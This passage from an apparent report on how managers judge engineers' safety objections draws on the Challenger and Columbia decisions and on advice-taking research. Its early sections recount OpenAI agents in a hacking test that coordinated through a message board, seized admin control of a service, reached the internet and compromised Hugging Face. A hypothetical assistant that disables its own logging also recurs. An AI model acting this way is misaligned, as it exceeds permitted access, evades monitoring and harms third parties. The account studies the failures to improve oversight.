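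On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. The staff who responded traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability and found that the agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice. A plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the responders may have felt that finding the source explained the activity.

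Late on 4 July, an internal software service failed under a build-up of agent activity. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, closed the security hole they had found and rebuilt the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the rebuild happened to wipe the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

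OpenAI wrote that at the time of the July repairs, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Responders had seen the board on 27 June, eight days before the company found the compromise, and another team had seen it about a month before that. The leaders had apparently heard about a broken service with a security hole, and they fixed both. If they had also known that agents had been cooperating for weeks and had already reached the internet, the compromise would have looked much less like an isolated fault.

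OpenAI's staff did not connect the attack on Hugging Face with the company's own agents until 20 July, about a week after it happened, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a worried customer.

OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it wrote "should have" and said that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs had contributed to the incident. The phrase "not apparent to leaders" refers only to the leaders in charge of incident response. Two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident with worries about test monitoring, according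 to a New York Times report quoted by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

### Why nobody was watching these tests

OpenAI already had tools that might have caught the agents sooner. The tools check a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, for signs of cheating or other unwanted behaviour. The company had mostly used them on its staff's coding agents and on many training runs, but did not run them on the hacking tests.

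When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, briefed reporters in August, the company said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. So someone had decided that a test of hacking ability, run with some safeguards turned off, was not among the company's riskiest work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on his personal blog that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", as quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was more critical, telling Fortune that keeping a close eye on agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

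Neither Pachocki, a computer scientist, nor Brockman, an engineer, is a nontechnical manager. Their company still misjudged where the danger lay, so it is hard to blame the incident on leaders who could not follow the technical details. Technical knowledge helps leaders understand a warning, but the warning still has to reach them, and they have to decide beforehand where to look for trouble.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have caught the agents and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate probably overstates what its tools could have done at the time, because during the investigation the company improved its monitors' ability to detect these kinds of behaviour. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and when an alert reached people on 27 June, they let the run continue.

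OpenAI had handled another case better. It reported that during limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods, staff monitoring the model noticed behaviour that earlier tests had missed and paused access to it. These staff were looking for unwanted behaviour, so they did not have to recognise it in a report about a failed software service.

### How much outsiders could check

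Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident without payment from OpenAI. They had six days, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and arranged for them to talk with staff.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated in the attack, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes, and did not see its report before publication. Every warning described above came before 8 July, and the investigators did not examine how staff had handled any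 of them. Jackson and Ford (2026) made these limits a main point of their criticism in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

The history of the warnings therefore rests on OpenAI's word. The company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but it does not say whether they checked who had told whom about the message board. It was also still reviewing its response to the early signs when it published the report. But OpenAI had no obvious motive to invent a team that saw the problem in May or on-call staff who let the run continue, since both make the company look worse. Those parts of its account are easier to believe than its statement that leaders did not know, which protects those leaders.

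### Where the two cases differ

At both organisations, people already had an explanation for what they saw. NASA's managers knew that shuttles lost foam and still returned, and OpenAI's responders knew that they were looking at a hacking test. Both organisations also went ahead with work after answering too narrow a question. Ham asked who had a requirement for pictures, when she needed to know whether anyone was worried about the wing. OpenAI repaired a service and restarted the tests, but it also needed to know what the agents had been doing with that service since May.

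But Rocha and his colleagues made a full safety objection. They asked NASA to do something different, and managers turned them down. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the team in May asked for anything. Its members may have raised an alarm that got lost, mentioned an oddity to a colleague, or told no one. If they told no one, the failure came at the first stage, when someone has to speak, and better channels to the top would not have helped.

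The managers also differed in what they knew. Ham knew that someone wanted pictures and could have phoned to find out why. If OpenAI's account is right, its incident leaders did not know there was anything to ask about. A manager in Ham's position needs to ask the people who did the analysis. When managers don't know an issue exists, they can't ask about it, so staff need a rule for when to pass it on.

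Stopping would also probably have been easier for OpenAI than for NASA. OpenAI could have kept the hacking tests switched off for another week and accepted the delay. NASA could not call Columbia back for inspection, and if pictures had shown a hole, the next step would have been a dangerous rescue that might have failed. If the people who approved the 7 July restart knew about the message board, their decision is therefore harder to defend than Ham's refusal, but it may be easier to defend if they did not know.

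The evidence is also more detailed for Columbia than for OpenAI. The Columbia board could quote emails, meeting transcripts and an unsent draft, so readers can see where the warning weakened. For OpenAI, outsiders have a list of dates and a few sentences about who knew what. One part of the company knew about the message board and, by the company's account, another did not, but outsiders can't tell whether someone softened the news, filed it in the wrong place or never sent it.

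OpenAI is now writing rules for which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. For the most severe automated alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Rules like these leave less to the judgement of whoever is on call, and the news from May would probably have gone further up under them. They work best for behaviour already on the list. If the company in the example had such a list but it did not mention a model that switches off its own logs, the team leader could still file the researcher's three failures as a logging bug.

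## How managers judge advice they cannot check

Suppose the product head hears about the three failures on Friday exactly as the researcher described them. He still can't check them, so he has to judge her instead. He knows how senior she is and can notice how sure she sounds. He can try to remember whether her earlier warnings came true, guess what she stands to gain from a delay, and ask whether other engineers agree with her. He will also compare her warning with what he already thinks about the model.

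### How far people move

Psychologists measure the effect of advice by asking people for an estimate, showing them an adviser's estimate and letting them revise their own. The weight of advice is how far they move, as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. If a manager expects a 1% chance that a release will fail, an engineer says 10%, and the manager settles on 3%, the weight is (3 − 1) ÷ (10 − 1), or about 0.22. The manager may feel that he gave the advice more weight than that, since he tripled his estimate.

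Whether a weight of 0.22 is enough depends on what is at stake. If a failure would cost the company $10 million and a $500,000 delay would remove the risk, the delay is worth its price when the chance of failure is above 5%. The manager puts the chance at 3%, so he releases the model. He would have delayed it only if he had given the engineer's advice a weight above 0.44.

In most experiments, people give advice less weight than their own opinions. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured this weight in three studies and in a fourth asked how much people would pay for advice. Participants could tell good advice from poor, but they discounted both.

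In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. He then showed them another student's answer to each question and paid them a bonus for accurate final answers. In those final answers, the students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27 out of 1, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than half the weight. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, so averaging the two answers would have been sensible. Even this limited use of advice cut the average error from about 56 years to 45, and Yaniv calculated that giving the advice more weight would have improved the answers only slightly.

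A manager who only wants a better estimate gets most of the benefit by considering a second opinion at all. But when he has to make a yes-or-no decision, how much weight he gives that opinion can change the outcome. In the example, averaging the two estimates would give 5.5% and lead to a delay, while an estimate of 3% leads to a release.

Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinions but not the adviser's reasons. If he is right, managers should discount an objection less when the engineer explains it, though a nontechnical manager may still be unable to tell whether the engineer's reasons are good.

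*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found a higher average weight of 0.39. How the adviser was described made the clearest difference. Participants gave a weight of 0.32 to advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 0.37 to those described neutrally and 0.48 to those whose description suggested good advice. With those weights, the manager in the example would end up at 3.9%, 4.3% or 5.3%, so he would delay the release only if he thought of the engineer as an expert.

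These averages may be too high, since Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. The participants were also estimating things like rents and coffee sales, and no product launch depended on their answers. If an engineer knows more than the manager, even a weight of 0.48 is too low.

An average also doesn't show how much people differ in their response to advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies. Overall, people most often compromised and seldom adopted the advice completely, but in some studies they rejected it outright more often than they compromised. An average weight of 0.22 could come from 100 managers who each move about a fifth of the way towards the engineer's estimate, or from 22 who accept the engineer's 10% and 78 who ignore it. None of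 the managers delays the release in the first case, but 22 do in the second.

### Confidence and track record

Managers have some reason to rely on an adviser's confidence, because confident people often do know more, but some people sound surer than they should. In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the things he called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. The other gave more extreme figures than his results justified.

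The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. Both advisers had predicted the same number of stocks correctly, but two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one, according to *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), Wake Forest University's announcement of the research before its publication. Price and Stone found that his confidence also made the students think he had been right more often.

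People mark advisers down for misplaced confidence when they can see that the advice was wrong. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people, most of them students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An adviser who claimed to have seen full-length pictures offered an answer, with an average confidence of either 95% or 30%. For the first five photographs, participants then learned the true weight. Confidence helped advisers who were right, but those who were confident and wrong got low credibility ratings.

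In a second study, participants either got no information about the adviser's accuracy or had to pay for it. Confident advisers then had more influence, whether or not they were accurate. The more confident the adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying information about his accuracy.

A product head's position is much closer to the one in the second study. If he delays the release and the researcher fixes the fault, he never finds out what would have happened otherwise. If he releases the model and nothing goes wrong for a month, a warning of a 10% risk may still have been correct. So when the researcher says she can't tell what caused the three failures, and a colleague says flatly that the test set-up did, the colleague has an advantage he may not deserve. The product head may also be less inclined to ask how the colleague knows.

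Palmeira and Heath (2025), however, found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain. Three unexplained failures make the situation uncertain, so a reflective product head might count the researcher's caution in her favour.

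A manager could also judge an engineer by her track record, but this is hard to do well. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form opinions of advisers quickly and revise them unevenly, so advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. This puts anyone who warns about unlikely events at a disadvantage. If an engineer gives ten separate warnings of a 10% risk, and every estimate is right, there is still a 35% chance that none of the failures will happen (0.9¹⁰). A manager who remembers only the outcomes would then conclude that she is always wrong.

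### Rank, motive, agreement and fit

Seniority is a convenient clue for a nontechnical manager, because other people in the company have already judged the person's expertise. But they judged the person's overall expertise, and a research director who has not looked at the logs may know less about these three failures than the tester who found them.

The product head may also wonder what the researcher wants. If a delay would cost her a bonus, her objection deserves more attention, since she is arguing against her own interest. If she has asked for two more weeks before every launch, he may suspect she just likes to have more time. According to *Trust is a two way street* (2025), people who trust an adviser are more likely to follow the advice without examining it closely. That saves time if the trust is deserved. However, the researcher's motive doesn't settle whether she is right, since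 even an engineer who has disliked the project from the start can find a real fault in it.

Agreement among engineers should count for a lot, but people seem to make poor use of it. Yaniv (2012) cites earlier work in which participants gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight of them. If everyone is equally well informed and works independently, a person should weight every opinion equally, including their own, which gives two others 67% of the total weight and eight others 89%. Engineers who have all read the same test log aren't independent, though, so eight signatures on the researcher's memo may amount to little more than one opinion. A single engineer who reproduces the failures on a different set-up adds a great deal.

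Managers accept a warning more easily when it is close to what they already believe. In another of Yaniv's experiments, the better-informed half of the participants gave a weight of 0.33 to answers close to their own, 0.27 to answers further away and 0.17 to the most distant ones. The less-informed half showed no clear pattern.

This gives an objector a reason to exaggerate. Participants gave distant advice less weight, but it still moved them more because it was further from their own estimates. Multiplying the average weights by the average distances suggests that the better-informed participants shifted by roughly 8 years for near advice and 16 for distant advice. An engineer who thinks the risk is 10% might therefore shift her manager's estimate more by saying 30%. If the results of Sah and colleagues apply, she would lose credibility later, but only if her manager learned that she had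 exaggerated.

### Power and self-doubt

A manager's power affects how readily he takes advice. In *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011), Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison and colleagues compared working professionals' ratings of their own power with coworkers' ratings of how well they took advice. Coworkers rated the professionals who felt more powerful as taking less advice. Three studies using estimation tasks found the same pattern, and two of them randomly assigned some participants more power. Power seemed to reduce advice taking by making people more confident in their own judgement. In the last study, the powerful participants' final answers were also less accurate.

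Tost, Gino and Larrick's *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (2012) reports four experiments on whether powerful people listen to experts. Participants who felt little power, or an ordinary amount, gave experts more weight than novices. Those who felt powerful discounted both about equally, partly because they felt they were competing with the adviser. When the experimenters encouraged powerful participants to feel cooperative, they gave experts more weight than novices. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an inquiry found that she had committed misconduct in four other papers. She denies the misconduct. The work of See and colleagues is safer to rely on because she had no part in it.

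Feeling powerful for a few minutes in a laboratory is also very different from running a division for ten years. The coworkers' ratings are more realistic, but they can't show that power caused the behaviour. People who ignore advice may be more likely to seek or gain power.

Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) found in *Managing to Stay in the Dark* that managers' self-doubt can do damage too. In a field study, managers who doubted their ability to do the job asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, people led to doubt their ability as managers sought fewer suggestions, thought worse of an employee who spoke up and were less willing to act on the employee's proposal. They appeared to be protecting their egos.

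These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of confidence. See and colleagues studied people's confidence in a particular judgement, while Fast and colleagues studied their confidence that they were good enough for the job. The best listener is probably someone who feels secure in his position and unsure of his estimate. A product head who has just moved to AI after fifteen years in ordinary software could easily be the reverse, with strong instincts about launches and a private fear that the researchers think he is out of his depth. If one of them starts her explanation with three terms he doesn't know, she will make the fear worse.

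Managers' views of the person objecting also affect how they judge the objection. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Burris distinguished challenging voice, which aims to change how things are done, from supportive voice, which aims to preserve it. In one field study and two experiments, managers saw employees who challenged them as more threatening and less loyal, rated them as worse performers, and were less willing to endorse their ideas.

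A safety objection is a form of challenging voice, meaning that it questions current plans or practices, but the researcher can soften it by connecting it to something the product head already wants. For example, if the company has promised its large customer a complete record of what the assistant does, she can present her objection as a way to help him keep that promise. She should still make the safety concern clear, because if he hears only a contract problem, he might reword the contract and leave the safety problem unresolved.

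### Whether technical managers listen better

Engineers sometimes assume that all this would matter less if their managers were engineers too. The best-known evidence for putting specialists in charge comes from Amanda Goodall, who studies what she calls expert leaders. In *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (2011), she traced the careers of the chief executives of the 100 top-ranked US hospitals in each of three specialties, including cancer. Hospitals with doctors in charge tended to rank higher. With Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald, she also found that American professional basketball teams did better under coaches who had been better players.

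Goodall cautions that the hospital study doesn't establish that doctors make better chief executives. Excellent hospitals may find it easier to attract doctors to the job. More important here, neither study measured how leaders responded to warnings. A doctor might improve a hospital by recruiting better surgeons and still rarely listen to its nurses.

*Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) used American and British surveys and found that workers were more satisfied with their jobs when they thought their supervisors were technically competent. Satisfaction also tended to rise when the supervisor's competence did, even if the worker stayed in the same job. Workers may like a competent boss partly because he understands what they tell him, but they may also like him because he solves their problems quickly, or rate him as competent because they like him.

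Yaniv's experiments suggest that knowledge can make people give advice less weight. In the study with 30 students, those whose initial answers were more accurate gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest. The gap was wider in the experiment that varied how far the advice was from participants' own answers, where the better-informed participants gave the most distant advice a weight of 0.17 and the others gave it 0.49.

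They had some reason to do so, since advice in that second experiment reduced the better-informed group's errors by only 6%, against 27% for the others. But their advisers were ordinary students. A manager who used to be an engineer has less excuse for preferring his own view to an AI researcher's, because the researcher has spent days with the evidence and he has not. If he last trained a model five years ago, he may also be confident about things that are no longer true.

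A technical background therefore seems more useful for checking an objection than for making someone willing to hear it. A former engineer could ask how the researcher knows that the model switched off the logging and notice if her answer was weak, so he would depend less on how sure she sounded. This helps only in the field he knows, and OpenAI's technically trained leaders still underestimated what their models could do before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether technical managers respond better to safety objections than nontechnical ones.

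### Credibility outside one's role

A manager may trust an engineer completely on technical matters and still discount her objection, because an objection is never purely technical. Gogoll calls this "credibility attenuation". Companies treat developers as authorities on how a system behaves, lawyers on the law, and product managers on customers. An engineer who says that a design is dangerous for vulnerable users is speaking partly about someone else's subject, so her claim loses credibility as it passes between departments.

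Gogoll describes an invented case at an insurance company. A data engineer notices that the pricing software derives facts about the people in customers' neighbourhoods from their addresses, so prices may follow race even though nobody entered race as a factor. When she raises this, a manager may ask her to run a statistical analysis, which turns her objection to the design into a measurement task. He may send the objection to the lawyers, who don't understand the software and advise the team to "proceed with caution". Her own team may say that they only build the model and that the actuaries decide how to use it. Someone else may tell her that she is overstepping her role. In each case the software stays unchanged, although nobody has told her that she is wrong.

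Gogoll accepts that dividing authority in this way is broadly rational, since nobody can judge every claim from scratch. The product head is right that the researcher doesn't know what a two-week delay would cost, but he would be wrong to assume that her expertise ends with the test log. How much harm an assistant could do while nobody is recording its actions depends on what it is able to do, and she knows more about that than he does. He can ask her how bad the harm might be and still decide whether the company should bear the risk.

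Gogoll also sketches a formula for the problem. If R is the number of ethically relevant points about a decision, and U is the number that someone recognises and a listener takes seriously enough to act on, the gap is 1 − U/R. In his example, a decision has ten relevant points. Six are visible to someone in the company, staff recognise three of those, and only one is taken seriously enough to act on, so the gap is 0.9.

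He concludes that fixing one cause of the gap while leaving the others alone brings no net improvement. But by his own numbers, the gap would fall to 0.7 if managers took all three recognised points seriously, even with no change in what staff could see or recognise. That gap is still large, so he is right that better listening is not enough. He made up the numbers to illustrate the argument, so they aren't evidence of how often engineers lose credibility in this way.

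Product managers may not feel able to judge such a claim either. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 38% of respondents had asked about a model or its data to understand possible limitations, although asking takes little time or money. One interviewee said that many people "don't even know how to conceptualize risk".

A manager in that position may pass the matter on because he has no view of his own to weigh against the engineer's, rather than because he discounts hers. If so, giving him better questions to ask would help, while urging him to trust engineers more would change little. But Smith and colleagues didn't measure how much product managers believed what engineers told them. Google funded their study, and the people who agreed to an interview may have cared more about the subject than most.

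### Making an objection checkable

Clear presentation may not be enough to get an objection accepted, and experts still disagree about whether clearer charts would have stopped the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. But the researcher can give the product head more to judge her objection by than her manner and job title.

An engineer can start by giving a range and explaining where it comes from. "I'm not sure" is honest but invites the manager to doubt her. She could say instead that 200 runs are too few to tell whether a fault happens once in 300 runs or once in 25. This shows him that the uncertainty comes from the evidence and that more runs would help.

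Lohre (2020) found that people rated someone who expressed personal uncertainty as much less competent than someone who described the situation as uncertain. They accepted both kinds of uncertainty as reasons to postpone a decision and gather more information. The finding comes from a conference poster, so it is weak evidence, but it fits with the other research on confidence.

The researcher can also name a result that would change her mind. She might promise to withdraw her objection if the assistant never switches off the logging in 1,000 runs on a different test set-up. If the true rate were 0.3%, the bottom of her range, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs would be only about 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). The product head can check whether the count is zero without understanding the model. The one technical question he should ask first is whether the model could recognise the new set-up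 as a test and behave better because of it.

Such an offer is also evidence about the engineer, because one who objects out of habit or has exaggerated would be reluctant to name a result that could prove her wrong. The product head can ask the colleague who blames the test set-up what result would change his mind. If he can't think of one, his confidence deserves less weight. The support for this approach comes mainly from logic and from experiments by Sah and colleagues, in which people were better at judging advisers once they could see the results. Those experiments didn't involve managers or safety objections. Some objections can't be tested this way because the feared event is too rare or too dangerous to try out.

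A concrete story can help get someone to pay attention. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent several months observing a technology organisation where many data scientists treated responsible AI (RAI) as paperwork. The researchers then used a language model to write "sticky stories", short accounts of harm meant to be concrete, severe, surprising and relevant to the reader's own product. In one, repair-scheduling software keeps postponing maintenance on a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

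In a study of 29 practitioners by Nahar and colleagues, those who read sticky stories spent about ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who read ordinary ones, and came up with five times as many new categories of harm. The effects are large, but the group was small, and most participants built AI systems rather than deciding on releases. The study measured how much people thought about harm, not whether they made better decisions.

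The stories were also invented, and a vivid story about an unlikely harm can mislead a manager as easily as inform him. The researcher can do better by taking the product head through one of the three failed runs, showing what the assistant was supposed to do, when it switched off the logging and what it did next. She should add that the other 197 runs were normal, or he will remember the failure and forget how rare it was.

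Some managers try to get the benefits of an objection by asking a colleague to argue against the plan as a devil's advocate. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) compared three versions of this role with a person who really held the minority view. The real dissenter stimulated the group's thinking more than any of the devil's advocates did. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

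These were small laboratory groups discussing a set problem, and the experimenters looked mainly at the thoughts and solutions people produced, which may not lead to better decisions. A devil's advocate can still be useful when everyone sincerely agrees and nobody has looked for faults. But the product head already has a colleague who really thinks the release should wait, so he can invite her to the launch meeting and let people question her instead of asking somebody else to make her case.

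## Who must prove what: the Challenger launch decision

Suppose the product head invites the researcher to the launch meeting and believes what she says about the three failures, but neither of them knows how the assistant will behave once the large customer is using it. When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses, so the release will go ahead if she has to show that it is dangerous and wait if its supporters have to show that it is safe.

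On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA managers and rocket engineers argued for more than two hours about whether cold weather made it dangerous to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers lost, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing its seven astronauts. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to find out why. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) quotes enough testimony for readers to follow the argument almost step by step.

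### How the seals worked

Two solid-fuel boosters, made by the contractor Morton Thiokol in Utah, helped lift the shuttle. Workers at the launch site assembled each booster from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around every joint between segments to keep the burning gas inside. The second ring was there in case the first failed.

When a booster ignited, the pressure bent its steel walls, and the gap that the first O-ring had to seal widened by up to 0.029 inches in about 0.6 seconds. The squeezed rubber ring had to spring back fast enough to keep the gap sealed. The Rogers Commission found that an O-ring at 75°F was five times as responsive as one at 30°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

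If the first ring was slow to seal, hot gas could blow past it and burn it away before it sealed. The second ring could help only if it took over early. In August 1985, Thiokol told NASA that the second ring would seal during the first 0.17 seconds, was less likely to do so over the next 0.16, and had only a slight chance after that. Cold could slow both rings at once, so the second ring offered the least protection in the conditions where the first was most likely to fail.

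The air temperature at launch was 36°F, and the coldest part of the joint that failed was about 28°F. Smoke came out of the joint less than a second after ignition.

### The warnings of 1985

In January 1985, a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest of any launch until then. Hot gas got past the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol told NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, that low temperature had made such leaks more likely. Thiokol also called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". An 18-page briefing at Marshall mentioned the cold, but the one-page version for NASA's top-level review did not.

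Thiokol then tested how well an O-ring could stay in contact with the metal as the gap between the parts widened. According to the Rogers Commission, it did at 100°F but lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended.

In June, engineers examined a joint near the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April. The first ring had never sealed, and gas had begun to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which required managers to address the problem before each flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

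On 31 July, Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force, but its members struggled to get help from the rest of the company. In October, Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager who worked on the seals, began a memo with the word "HELP!"

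But Thiokol had been inconsistent. In August, its managers joined Marshall's in telling NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem closed in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, later said he did so "because I was asked to do it." Allan McDonald, who sent it to NASA, argued against the launch seven weeks later. So when Thiokol's engineers asked for a delay, they were contradicting months of their company's advice, and NASA's managers could reasonably ask what had changed.

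### The teleconference

On the afternoon of 27 January, Ebeling heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight and called his colleagues together. At 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, 34 people at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center joined a conference call.

Boisjoly explained why cold rubber might seal too slowly. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but that he knew the conditions were "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that he had inspected both boosters and that the leak on the 53°F flight was much worse. Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

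George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Witnesses quoted Mulloy as saying, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy testified that he might have used some of those words. He said he meant that Thiokol wanted to create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

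Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for boosters, asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but they took about 30. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then said they had to make a management decision. By Boisjoly's account, Mason told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat".

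Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m., Kilminster rejoined the call and read a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle projects manager, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had already had his say and accepted that managers had the right to decide. The NASA managers had not heard the private discussion, so they could easily have mistaken the silence for agreement.

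Half an hour later, Reinartz and Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea but did not mention the argument about the O-rings.

Lund and Hardy were senior engineering managers, so neither fits this report's definition of a nontechnical manager. But nobody had evidence of how a real joint would behave in flight at around 30°F, so on that question they were in much the same position as the product head.

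### How the burden shifted

Before a flight, NASA normally expected its contractors to show that they were ready. That evening, Boisjoly felt that his side had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and said he should have noticed the change but did not.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, pointed out at the hearing that Boisjoly could not have proved that every seal would fail. Challenger's boosters had six joints of this type, and five of them did not fail.

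Suppose one company stops a launch only if the estimated chance of disaster is above 50%, while another launches only if it is below 1%. If engineers at both companies estimate the chance at 13%, the first company will launch and the second won't, even if their engineers and managers agree on every fact about the rocket.

Each side at the teleconference could say that the other was proposing something new. Mulloy saw Thiokol as asking for a new rule, and people who want to change a rule usually have to justify it. The engineers saw NASA as proposing to fly in colder conditions than any shuttle had flown in before. The engineers had the better argument, because 24 flights at 53°F or above are weak evidence about a flight at around 30°F.

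NASA's managers had reason to question the 53°F limit, which was the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Thiokol had fired boosters on the ground at 40°F, 45°F and 49°F without recorded O-ring damage, although the boosters lay on their sides and workers had smoothed the putty that protected the rings. McDonald testified that he could see why NASA objected to 53°F but not why it would accept anything below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which the motor was supposedly qualified. He doubted that it was fully qualified even to 40°F. A limit of 40°F would have been easier to defend and would still have ruled out the launch.

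The same thing happened the next morning. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, worried that ice from the launch tower might hit the heat-resistant tiles, and told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight. Aldrich's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and he took Rockwell's statement as a reservation rather than a refusal. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but criticised NASA for appearing to require proof that the launch was unsafe.

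The ice did not cause the accident, so if NASA had postponed the launch because of Rockwell's doubts about it, the decision would have been right even though NASA was mistaken about the danger. Requiring the people who want to launch to prove that it is safe will delay some launches that would have gone well.

### What the flight record showed

NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights. On seven of these, engineers found damage to the O-rings between booster segments. Those seven flights launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which shows no obvious link between cold and damage. On the evening before the Challenger launch, people compared only these seven flights. *Case study*, a chapter in an online statistics text, explains that the engineers left out the undamaged flights because they thought those gave no information about the effect of temperature.

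All 16 undamaged flights had launched at 66°F or above. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. (The Rogers Commission gives three of 20 because it includes the flight whose boosters sank.) The researcher could make the same mistake by looking only at her three failures. If all three happened in long coding sessions, she would learn little until she knew how many of the 197 normal runs were also long.

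If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 0.4% (35 ÷ 8,855). This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after seeing the results. A change in NASA's leak test may have contributed to the damage, but it does not explain the pattern alone. In early 1984, NASA raised the test's pressure, which tended to blow holes in the protective putty, and all four cold flights came after that. Among the 15 flights that had the stronger test, all four cold ones had damage, compared with only two of the 11 warmer ones.

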